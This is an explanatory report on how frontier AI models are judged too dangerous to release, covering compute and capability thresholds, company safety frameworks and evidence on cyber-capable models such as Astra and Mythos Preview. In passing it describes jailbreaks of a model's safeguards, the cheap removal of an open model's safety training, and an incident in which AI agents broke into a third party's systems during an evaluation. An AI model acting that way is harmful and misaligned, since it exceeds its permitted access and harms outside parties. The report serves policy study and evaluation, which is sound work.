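# Expert disagreement over when frontier AI models should be restricted

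## What a capability threshold is and what it can trigger

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which an AI model must be given stronger safeguards, made less widely available or withheld from release. These thresholds mostly concern frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) counted twelve companies that had published safety policies with such thresholds since the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States now refer to those policies in legislation. Security researchers, biologists, AI scientists and officials disagree about where the thresholds should lie, how to tell whether a model has reached one, and whether restricting the model reduces harm.

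The disagreement intensified in June 2026 over two models from the developer Anthropic. Claude Fable 5 was open to the public, with safeguards meant to prevent its use in cyberattacks, while Claude Mythos 5, whose underlying capabilities were said to be the same, was open only to vetted organizations. On June 12 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Officials believed that someone had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Two days later a group of security leaders published an open letter against the order, and SC Media soon counted 126 signatures. The signatories called models of this class "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting software flaws, and named other models, one of them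 Chinese and free to download, that could do what had alarmed the government. Neither side denied that Fable 5 could find flaws in code, but they disagreed over whether this made it dangerous enough to restrict.

### The vocabulary

Much of the language comes from computer security. Suppose the latch on a certain make of front door slips when someone slides a stiff card into the gap. The weak latch is a vulnerability, which in software means a flaw that could let someone make a program do what it should not. The card, cut to the right shape, is an exploit, which in software means code or input that uses the flaw to cause an unauthorized effect. A locksmith who uses the card to open an empty flat while the manufacturer watches has given a proof of concept, a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real. If the manufacturer didn't know about the flaw until a burglar used it, the latch was a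 zero-day vulnerability, because the manufacturer had zero days to fix it.

In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook who led the June letter, believes the White House was alarmed by Fable 5's skill at writing proofs of concept. Proofs of concept are dual use because an attacker can treat one as a blueprint for breaking into a system, and a security team needs the same blueprint to understand how to protect it.

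Safeguards are measures that limit what users can get from a model: training that makes it refuse some requests, monitoring, account checks, and classifiers. A classifier is a smaller AI system that detects and blocks harmful requests or answers, much as a spam filter blocks junk email. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should block. It is universal if it works across a whole class of harmful tasks. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and the government's evidence concerned a narrow one that essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws.

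Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers it learned in training. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) write that a developer who releases such a model can no longer monitor its use, revoke access, update its safeguards or withdraw it. They also cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an older open-weight model, for under $200 of computing.

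Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than with the tools they would otherwise use. For example, satellite navigation gives a visitor to a city a lot of uplift but a local taxi driver hardly any. A related concept, marginal risk, is the risk a model adds for society as a whole beyond what existing models and tools make possible.

### Compute, risk and test scores

A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers a consequence. Stelling and colleagues describe an "if-then" form, in which a company must bring its controls up to a matching level when a measured warning sign reaches a set level. In cybersecurity, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, the relevant abilities are usually helping people with little training mount sophisticated attacks and carrying out a whole attack without human involvement. Discussions of restriction often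 replace these abilities with something easier to count or closer to what people fear.

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the easiest measure to calculate. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives three reasons regulators like it: developers can estimate it before training begins, outsiders can verify it afterwards, and a high threshold exempts universities and small companies because large training runs cost millions of dollars.

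Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is classed as having "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", and regulators presume that it does once its training compute passes 10^25 operations. The legal test is therefore capability, and compute is a proxy for it. A developer may contest the presumption by arguing that its model does not match the most advanced ones, and the European Commission may also give a model below the threshold the same classification, according to its *General FAQ*. Crossing the threshold does not ban a model, but the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission can also evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according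 to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

California and New York use a figure ten times higher and rely on it more heavily. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. The law firm Davis Polk reports the same figure in New York's RAISE Act. California's law has applied since January 1, 2026, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to KPMG. Both laws make the figure part of the definition, so they don't cover a model trained with less computation, however capable it is.

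Federal policy now relies less on compute thresholds. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era export rule on model weights. The government does not enforce the rule. Trump's order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, instead has agencies build a classified process for testing cyber capabilities and use the results to decide when a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

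There are good reasons for the change. If a worrying ability takes 2 × 10^26 operations to reach this year, and better methods halve the requirement annually, a developer could reach it in two years with 5 × 10^25 operations. That is half the Californian figure, so the law would not apply. Changes in how developers train models add to the problem. Epoch AI, a research group, examined reasoning training, the later stage in which a model learns to work through problems step by step. For o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, this stage probably took less than a tenth of the compute used in GPT-4o's initial training, yet it brought large gains. If that ratio holds as developers scale the method up, a model could stay far below a legal threshold and still surpass the abilities lawmakers had in mind when they set it. Developers can also use more compute when a model is answering, which a count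 of training operations leaves out. The *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* warns that this may make thresholds less useful.

Training compute still helps indicate how capable a model is. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compared models at equal budgets for answering and found that those with more training compute performed better at every budget. But a fixed threshold can also cover too many models. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would soon pass the EU's threshold, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it despite requests from experts and governments. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold in 2025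 to spare their own companies.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended using compute as an "initial filter" to choose which models deserve a closer look, and the Frontier Model Forum suggests much the same. Compute is not a sound basis for deciding much beyond that. For example, a count of training operations could not have settled whether Fable 5 was too dangerous for foreign nationals.

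A risk threshold limits the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, which is close to what people fear but very hard to measure. In an invented example, a thousand people try to use a model for an attack, one in a hundred succeeds, and each success does $10 million in damage. The expected harm is 10 × $10 million, or $100 million. If safeguards then stop 95% of the attempts, the expected harm falls to $5 million, even though the model's capability hasn't changed. So someone can accept that a model has crossed a capability threshold and still call the risk tolerable. But every input to the calculation can be disputed, and companies have mostly avoided writing such calculations down. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve company policies on how well they defined the risk the company would accept, and none reached 25%.

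A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, and a model's score is evidence about its capability. A score of 90% means that the model solved nine in ten tasks, but whether it could break into a hospital's network has to be inferred. The score may be high because the tasks leaked into the training data, or because they have become so easy that all the leading models do well. Toh and Jain rank compute as the crudest indicator of capability, benchmarks as better, and tests built around a specific danger as the best and most expensive. In cybersecurity, those tests include cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where evaluators see whether a model can carry out a whole attack. Even then, someone has to judge whether the result amounts to the "significant" or "meaningful" uplift described in company policies.

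### What can follow when a model crosses the line

The possible responses run roughly from mild to severe.

1. The developer adds safeguards and the public keeps the model. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on these terms. Its safeguards were broad enough to draw complaints from many users, and it kept customer data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks.
2. The developer tiers access, giving vetted users a more capable or less restricted model than the public gets. About 200 members of Anthropic's Project Glasswing had Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, on this basis.
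3. The developer stages the release, so that some users get the model earlier than others. Mayer Brown describes another company that, at the government's request, gave its new models first to a small group of partners in June 2026 and expected to widen access within weeks.
4. A government requires a licence, and officials decide who may use the model. The June 12 order did this for foreign nationals. Only ten days before, Trump had signed the June 2 order, which, as the law firm Alston & Bird points out, expressly disclaimed any authority to create licensing requirements for AI models.
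5. The developer does not release the model. Its own staff may go on using it, and someone could still steal it. California's law accordingly makes large developers cover internal use in the safety policies they publish.
6. The developer stops developing the model, or more capable successors, until it has adequate controls. Stelling and colleagues think that company policies should commit to a pause when controls fall short. Most of the policies they read use phrases such as "may consider" at this point.

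One step can turn into another. Anthropic could not separate foreign nationals from its other users at short notice, so a licence requirement led it to withdraw both models for everyone. Two weeks later the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5, which made the measure close to tiered access. Most of the steps also work only while the developer holds the only copies of a model, so they are no longer available once an open-weight model is released.

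Experts can agree that a model has crossed a capability threshold and still disagree about what to do. Suppose two researchers both accept that a model lets novices write working exploits. One expects attackers to have an equivalent within three months, and wants to give defenders tiered access now so they can repair what they can. The other expects the vetted group to leak, and wants no release. More testing of the model would not settle this, because they disagree about how soon attackers will have a rival model and whether 200 organizations can be trusted not to leak. Positions in the real dispute were also mixed. Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran, opposed the government's order but also criticized some signatories of the letter who, in his view, were playing down offensive abilities they had earlier presented as a threat. Anthropic also opposed the order, but said it supported a government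 power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute.

### Who takes part, and what they are placed to know

Software defenders protect the systems of companies and public bodies. At least 26 of the June signatories were current or former heads of information security, by SC Media's count. They know how long repairs take, which tools their teams rely on and how losing one would affect their work. They know less about what attackers can do, so the signatories were making an educated guess when they wrote that the Chinese government probably had private capabilities beyond the published ones.

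Vulnerability researchers look for flaws for a living, so they can judge whether a model's finding is new and how far a proof of concept is from a usable attack. Stamos made this kind of distinction when he told Axios that only the Mythos models could turn proofs of concept into fully autonomous attacks. He also said that nobody could give Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and ask for every security bug.

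AI evaluators give the same tasks to many models and try to break the models' safeguards. Before Fable 5's launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organizations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards. Evaluators can compare models better than anyone else can, but the Frontier Model Forum still lists how test results translate into real-world harm as an open question.

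Biosecurity specialists know which steps in producing a dangerous pathogen most people fail at, and how bad an outbreak could be. Their evidence is limited because the experiment that would settle the matter would be unethical.

Developers' staff see a model first, often without its safeguards, and hold the records of how customers use it, but they work for the company that sells it. Government officials have intelligence about attackers that none of the others can see. Because the testing process under the June 2 order is classified, outside experts will have little way to check officials' conclusions.

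## What the written thresholds say

Since an update in April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has set two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for biology, cyberattacks and AI's ability to improve itself. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) sets out the cyber wording alongside that of five other developers. A model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that stop attackers from working on a larger scale. It could do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that are useful in practice. A model reaches Critical if it can either build working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" for many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new way of attacking a hardened target when given only a broad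 goal.

A hardened system is one whose owners have closed the easy ways in, for example by installing every update and requiring a second proof of identity at login. Suppose someone tells a model to obtain a hospital's payroll records. If the network is decently maintained and the model gets in by combining known techniques, that points to High. If the network is properly hardened and the model has to devise its own approach, that points to Critical. Someone still has to decide where "reasonably hardened" ends and whether the approach was new.

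The High and Critical levels differ more clearly in what OpenAI has to do. According to The Decoder, a High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether the safeguards are good enough, but OpenAI's management makes the final decision.

### The first Critical model

In February 2026, OpenAI first released a model that it treated as High for cybersecurity. Six months later, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. OpenAI tightened the protection of the model's weights and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new security requirements. It also began monitoring every use in which Astra acted through tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development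 in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) put the overhead of this monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power used by the monitored work.

On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first. Some of the evidence came from ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can build exploits for known vulnerabilities. Astra scored 100%. OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into the training data, so it assembled 20 more recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-day vulnerabilities in the process. In sessions led by experts, it built an attack that escaped from a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer when the browser opened a file. It also got from an ordinary user account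 to full control of a hardened operating system. These results are serious, but the definition refers to "many" hardened systems, and the expert sessions OpenAI described covered one browser and one operating system, so OpenAI had to judge that these were representative.

The company also stopped some training for two weeks that summer. OpenAI said it slowed down because of both the early evidence about Astra and what it calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which its AI agents broke into a third party's systems during a cyber evaluation. It delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, until August 28. It is unclear how much work the rating would have stopped without the incident.

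OpenAI's definition of Critical hardly changed during this time. The version the Forum printed in February 2026 has the same two conditions as the one OpenAI applied in September. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 update, called the Critical threshold "extremely high", and a model met it less than a year and a half later. The legal setting did change, and in May OpenAI (2026) added a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit Californian and European rules, keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. In August it said it would revise the Preparedness Framework too.

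### How other developers word it

The Forum's February report gives Anthropic's threshold as the ability to "significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated destructive cyberattacks. Its examples include new chains of zero-day exploits, complex malware, and large intrusions that are hard to detect. The wording does not require the target to be hardened or the model to work alone, so a model that made a skilled team of attackers much faster could qualify.

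A model reaches Google DeepMind's "Cyber uplift level 1" if it gives enough uplift in high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". The definition doesn't mention any technique. The Forum classes the level as a capability threshold, but it is close to a risk threshold because it depends on expected harm.

The table compares these thresholds with one each from Meta and Microsoft, using the wording of February 2026.

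| Developer and level | Ability | Target | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automating whole operations, or finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities | "Reasonably hardened" for whole operations | Little or none, since the model automates the work |
| OpenAI, Critical | Building zero-day exploits of every severity, or devising and carrying out new attacks | Hardened | None, or only a broad goal |
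| Anthropic, Cyber Operations | Enhancing or automating sophisticated destructive attacks | Not specified | Any amount |
| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | Uplift that adds expected harm at severe scale | Not specified | Any amount |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | Breaking into a corporate-scale network from start to finish | Protected according to best practice, e.g. fully patched | None |
| Microsoft, Critical | Helping a low-skilled person exploit major vulnerabilities, or experts carry out new attacks | Hardened, where experts are attacking | A person leads |

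Because of these differences, the same model could meet one company's threshold but not another's. For example, a model that lets ten professional attackers do the work of thirty, but needs them to steer it throughout, could well meet Anthropic's threshold. It could well meet Microsoft's too if the team used it for new attacks on hardened targets. It would not meet OpenAI's Critical level, and it might not even reach High, which depends on automation. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected to this in 2025, arguing that AI could "massively boost" human attackers before it automated anything, and that this would already be frightening.

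The Forum's table also lists abilities but not what each company must do when a model has them. Two companies could adopt the same threshold and still respond differently, one by adding a classifier and the other by holding the model back.

### Why the Forum finds the line hard to fix

The Frontier Model Forum's report, based on discussions among experts at its member companies, describes an emerging consensus about which abilities to watch. The companies have not agreed on how much of any ability is too much, and the Forum gives several reasons why that is difficult to decide.

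Written thresholds can become outdated because computer security keeps changing. New vulnerabilities appear, defenders patch old ones, and an ability that looks advanced today may become ordinary defensive practice. For example, nearly every company treats the discovery of zero-day exploits as a major marker. If every security team had a tool that routinely found zero-days, a threshold based only on that ability would apply to a standard product.

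The thresholds also use unclear terms. Some words, such as "significant" uplift, are undefined. Several thresholds depend on the target being well protected, but the companies do not agree on what counts as best practice in security.

It is also unclear whose attacks a threshold should cover. Most frameworks focus on people with little skill and generally leave out the well-resourced groups, often working for states, that could do the most damage. Microsoft's Critical level is an exception. The Forum leaves open whether to worry more about one attacker who carries out an enormous attack or about thousands of novices who together overwhelm defenders.

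These difficulties are real, and a changing field is a good reason to revise a definition every year, but it doesn't explain why "significant" has no definition at all. The companies could, for instance, agree on a standard network with specified protections, call it "hardened" for 2027, and replace it when it became too easy. The Forum itself suggests that companies may need to agree on what "state of the art" security means.

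### Zero Energy

The UK government has built something close to such a network. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reported on the hardest cyber range the Institute had made so far. Unlike the Institute's earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no weak path planted for models to find, so a model has to discover a way in that the designers left unintentionally. The designers had also analysed the likely threats to the network and had its security design reviewed, according to the Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

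Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the Institute worked on the range for five months with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released earlier in the autumn, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The Institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that his team had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

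GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. At $168 each, $10,000 would pay for almost sixty GPT-6.2 Astra runs. None of the thresholds in the table mentions cost, though OpenAI's High level is about attackers working on a larger scale, and cheap runs are one way to do that.

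Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three important limits of the test. The Institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start.

Switching off the safeguards is a reasonable way to test what a model is capable of, but the result does not show what a member of the public could do with it. The lack of defenders matters more to whether the network counts as "hardened", because a well-protected company usually has people or software looking for intruders, and 15 hours is a long time to go unnoticed. Without defenders, the test also could not show whether the models' intrusions were "hard-to-detect", one of the examples in Anthropic's threshold. The setup error matters for OpenAI's condition that the model should need only a broad goal, because these models started with some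 access that they should not have had. All the runs were on one network, so they are weaker evidence about other networks than successes on a dozen different ones would be.

Even so, the result fits some of the written thresholds closely. Meta's Cyber 1 describes an automated break-in to a corporate-scale network that follows best practice, and Zero Energy follows many such practices. The result is also evidence that the models meet OpenAI's condition about new strategies, because they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the Institute had not seen in its ranges before. The result fits Google DeepMind's wording least well, because the models worked alone and the test did not measure how much they would help a human attacker. A simulated break-in also gives no estimate of expected harm.

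*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private evaluator Irregular, describes tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges graded Hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any graded Elite. The Institute concluded that its own results support the Critical rating for both Astra models. Together with the browser and operating-system exploits, those results make the rating reasonable, but nobody has yet shown the same success against a network with an alert security team.

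### What the rating required of a model in use

Both models were already on the market when the Institute published. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of organizations and then, over the following days, to paying ChatGPT users and developers who build on its models, as it had announced at launch. GPT-6.2 Astra had been out for about two weeks, and OpenAI had rated it Critical from the start. The Institute's finding confirmed a decision OpenAI had already made, so it created no new obligation for the company under the framework.

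OpenAI can release a model rated "Critical" to the public if its safeguards are strong enough. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) had promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, and OpenAI decided in September that Astra's safeguards met that standard. One piece of evidence was that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and account checks added further protection. OpenAI also limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first, and planned to give defenders wider access later. Whether a 91.5% refusal rate is enough, even with these other safeguards, is again a matter of judgement. The 2025 critique had already argued that it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for safeguards against misuse.

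Critical is also the top of OpenAI's scale. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in little more than a third of the time GPT-6 Astra needed, at about 40% of the cost, but both are rated Critical. A successor that could defeat an alert security team would be Critical too. OpenAI recognized part of this problem in August, when it wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

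### Vague terms, self-grading and freedom to revise

Stelling and colleagues made the most systematic criticism of company frameworks, scoring the twelve policies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from established risk management, including practice in aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's policy scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could have improved a great deal without inventing anything. Most scored close to zero on committing to look for unknown risks, and seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors.

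Stelling and colleagues say that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also say that they checked only whether a commitment was present in writing, not how good it was or whether the company kept it. A company may do more than it has committed to in writing, as OpenAI did when it extended its monitoring in August 2026, or it may do less. The study dates from December 2025, so it does not cover later revisions.

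Its complaint about vague language fits the Astra case well. Words such as "severe" and "acceptable" are not tied to measurable conditions, so an outsider cannot predict what a company will do or check afterwards whether it kept its word. The law may be making this worse. California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. A promise to consider pausing is much harder to break than a promise to pause at a stated test score, so a company's lawyers may prefer the vaguer wording.

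Self-grading looks less bad here than critics might expect. OpenAI gave its own model the highest rating and delayed parts of its development and release, and an outside body later supported the rating. But OpenAI also graded its own safeguards, and that grade allowed the release to go ahead. The Institute's test could not check that grade because the safeguards were off.

Companies can also rewrite their policies at any time. OpenAI (2023) called the first version of its framework "a living document". Stelling and colleagues found revisions that had made commitments weaker or less specific. Without a change log and stated reasons, outsiders could not easily tell whether a company had learned something or backed down. Some companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could lower standards across the industry.

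Developers reply that rigid thresholds would soon be wrong. The Frontier Model Forum points to how quickly security changes, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes the company as "constantly refining" its practices. Stelling and colleagues accept that some discretion may be pragmatic while technical uncertainty is so great. Events in 2026 partly support the developers. ExploitBench stopped being informative once Astra scored 100%, so a threshold tied to an ExploitBench score would have needed replacing. But OpenAI could still use the description of Critical more than a year after the update.

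This suggests that companies could keep their descriptions of dangerous abilities fairly stable, change the tests as needed, and publish the reason for each change. That would address much of the criticism without tying anyone to an outdated benchmark. It would not settle whether a company should promise in advance to stop. Such a promise is expensive if the threshold is in the wrong place, but without one, outsiders have to rely on the company's judgement when it has the most to lose by stopping. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training and decided for itself when it was safe to resume.

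## How experts read the evidence on Claude Mythos Preview

Nearly five months before OpenAI rated Astra Critical, Anthropic kept a model from the public because of its hacking ability. On April 7, 2026, it announced Claude Mythos Preview and offered it only to selected companies and open-source developers, through Project Glasswing. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities in every major operating system and every major web browser when a user asked it to. It also reported that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked the model for an exploit overnight and found a working one in the morning. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to do this, and its researchers attributed the ability to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

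At first, outsiders could check very little of this. Developers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws, so Anthropic kept the rest secret and published cryptographic hashes of some of its reports. When Anthropic releases one of these reports, anyone can compute its hash and compare it with the published one to confirm that the same report existed in April. Until then, outsiders can't use the hash to judge the report's quality.

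Experts disagreed about how much to believe claims about Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data-transfer program with perhaps thirty billion installations. After Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl's code, Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, attributed the excitement about the model mainly to marketing. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) concluded that there was much more to it than hype, though Stenberg and Epoch AI were mostly judging different abilities.

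### Finding a flaw and using it

Finding a flaw in software is much easier than writing an attack that exploits it reliably, because modern systems have several layers of protection. A single flaw often lets an attacker do only one forbidden thing, such as read a small piece of memory, which is of little use alone. To take over the machine, the attacker has to combine several flaws in the right order. Carlini and colleagues reported nearly a dozen cases in which Mythos Preview combined two, three or four flaws to get from an ordinary user account to full control of a Linux system.

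Anthropic's own figures show the largest change in exploit building. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier public model, had found flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, but it turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. In the same experiment, Mythos Preview built working exploits 181 times and gained partial control another 29 times. The test left out the browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer, so these exploits would not have been enough to take over someone's machine.

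Carlini and colleagues were more modest about discovery. They told defenders that public models such as Opus 4.6 were already "extremely competent" at finding vulnerabilities, and that Mythos Preview found more of them and more severe ones. Earlier evidence supports their assessment of Opus 4.6. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported in March that the model had found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes the browser, rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox flaws it fixed in 2025.

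### Four kinds of evidence

The simplest test is a capture-the-flag puzzle. Its designer hides a string of text, the flag, in a deliberately flawed system, and the model has to break in to retrieve it. The AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that no model could solve any of its expert-level puzzles before April 2025, and that Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at them. But each puzzle tests one or two skills in isolation, whereas a real attack may need dozens of steps across many machines.

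Puzzles also become less useful as tests when models improve. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes six tasks that would each take a human expert at least eight hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads and writes) per task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI lifted the limit. Evaluators call a test saturated once the leading models all score this highly.

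Exploit benchmarks start from a known flaw. ExploitBench, on which Astra later scored 100%, supplies the flawed version of Chrome's JavaScript engine and the patch that fixed it, then automatically checks how many of 16 increasingly serious abilities the model has gained. This measures exploit building well but not the discovery of flaws, because the patch shows where the flaw is. Leaked answers are a risk here too. When Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to exploit a set of old Linux flaws, the model referred in a few cases to published walkthroughs.

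Scores also depend on the test settings. ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 known flaws, gives models two hours per task, and its main version switches off common protections. Its creators also told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of the flaws could let an attacker run code, so a score of 65% might be close to the highest possible.

Cyber ranges test whether a model can carry out the steps of an attack in sequence. In AISI's range The Last Ones, a model has to complete 32 steps to take over a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, nobody defends the network, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens and found that Mythos Preview was still making progress as it neared the limit, so some attempts may have failed because they ran out of tokens.

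The last kind of evidence is flaws that models find in real software. If nobody knew about a flaw before, the model can't have memorized it. Comparing models this way is difficult because the number of flaws found depends on how much someone spent, how thoroughly others had already searched the code, and how much help the model had. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, took about a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. It uncovered a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash machines remotely, plus several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be. A tester who already knows where a flaw is can show a model the relevant code and avoid most of that expense.

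### Building exploits

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit building, into a single index. It then fitted a trend line to models' scores since early 2025 and measured how many months ahead of the line each new model was. The version of Mythos Preview released in April was about 7 months ahead (90% interval 3 to 13 months), so it scored what the trend predicted for a model released around November. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, so the size of the gap between the two models is quite uncertain.

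*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Mythos Preview reached ExploitBench's top level, where an attacker can run any code in the JavaScript engine, for 21 of 41 flaws. Only one other entry on the scoreboard reached that level, for two flaws, and it used a proprietary set of supporting tools. Luck could not plausibly explain a difference that large. Seunghyun Lee, one of the benchmark's creators, had once discussed a plan of attack with another exploit writer and dropped it as too complex. Mythos Preview carried out that plan without any published example to follow.

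On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 of 898 tasks, and Opus 4.6 did so in 15. If 65% of the tasks are possible, those scores are about 27% and under 3% of the achievable total. Like Mythos Preview, one other model often succeeded against the Linux kernel.

A third benchmark, SCONE-bench, requires models to find as well as exploit flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. Anthropic used 12 contracts that real attackers had robbed after the models' training data ended, and Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all of them. In simulation it stole $35 million, $15 million more than the next model. The sample is small, though, and one or two contracts accounted for much of the $15 million difference.

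Anthropic ran the trials of its own models on all three benchmarks, and it gains commercially if customers believe those models are ahead of OpenAI's. ExploitBench's creators, from Carnegie Mellon University and the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd, provided a decent check by going through the results and transcripts. ExploitGym came mainly from academic researchers, with contributions from staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. SCONE-bench is the least independent of the three because Anthropic helped create it. Epoch AI has no security product to sell, but its index relies on many scores that developers reported for their own models.

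One of Anthropic's showcase examples is weaker evidence than the benchmarks. Mythos Preview found and exploited a 17-year-old flaw in the file-sharing server of the FreeBSD operating system, with no human help after the first request. Carlini and colleagues call the flaw fairly straightforward, and the protections that would normally hinder an exploit didn't apply. According to the security blog flyingpenguin, an outside team had already used Opus 4.6 to build two working exploits for it in about four hours, soon after FreeBSD published the flaw. Carlini and colleagues mention this result but point out that Opus 4.6 needed human guidance. In this case, then, the newer model removed the need for guidance, but Opus 4.6 could already build a working exploit with it.

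Mythos Preview also had clear limits. After several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, it had found multiple flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but the kernel's layered defences prevented it from exploiting any of them. Its successful Linux exploits started from a user account on the machine. It also failed to build a working exploit for a flaw it had found in software that separates cloud customers from each other.

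### Two versions under one name

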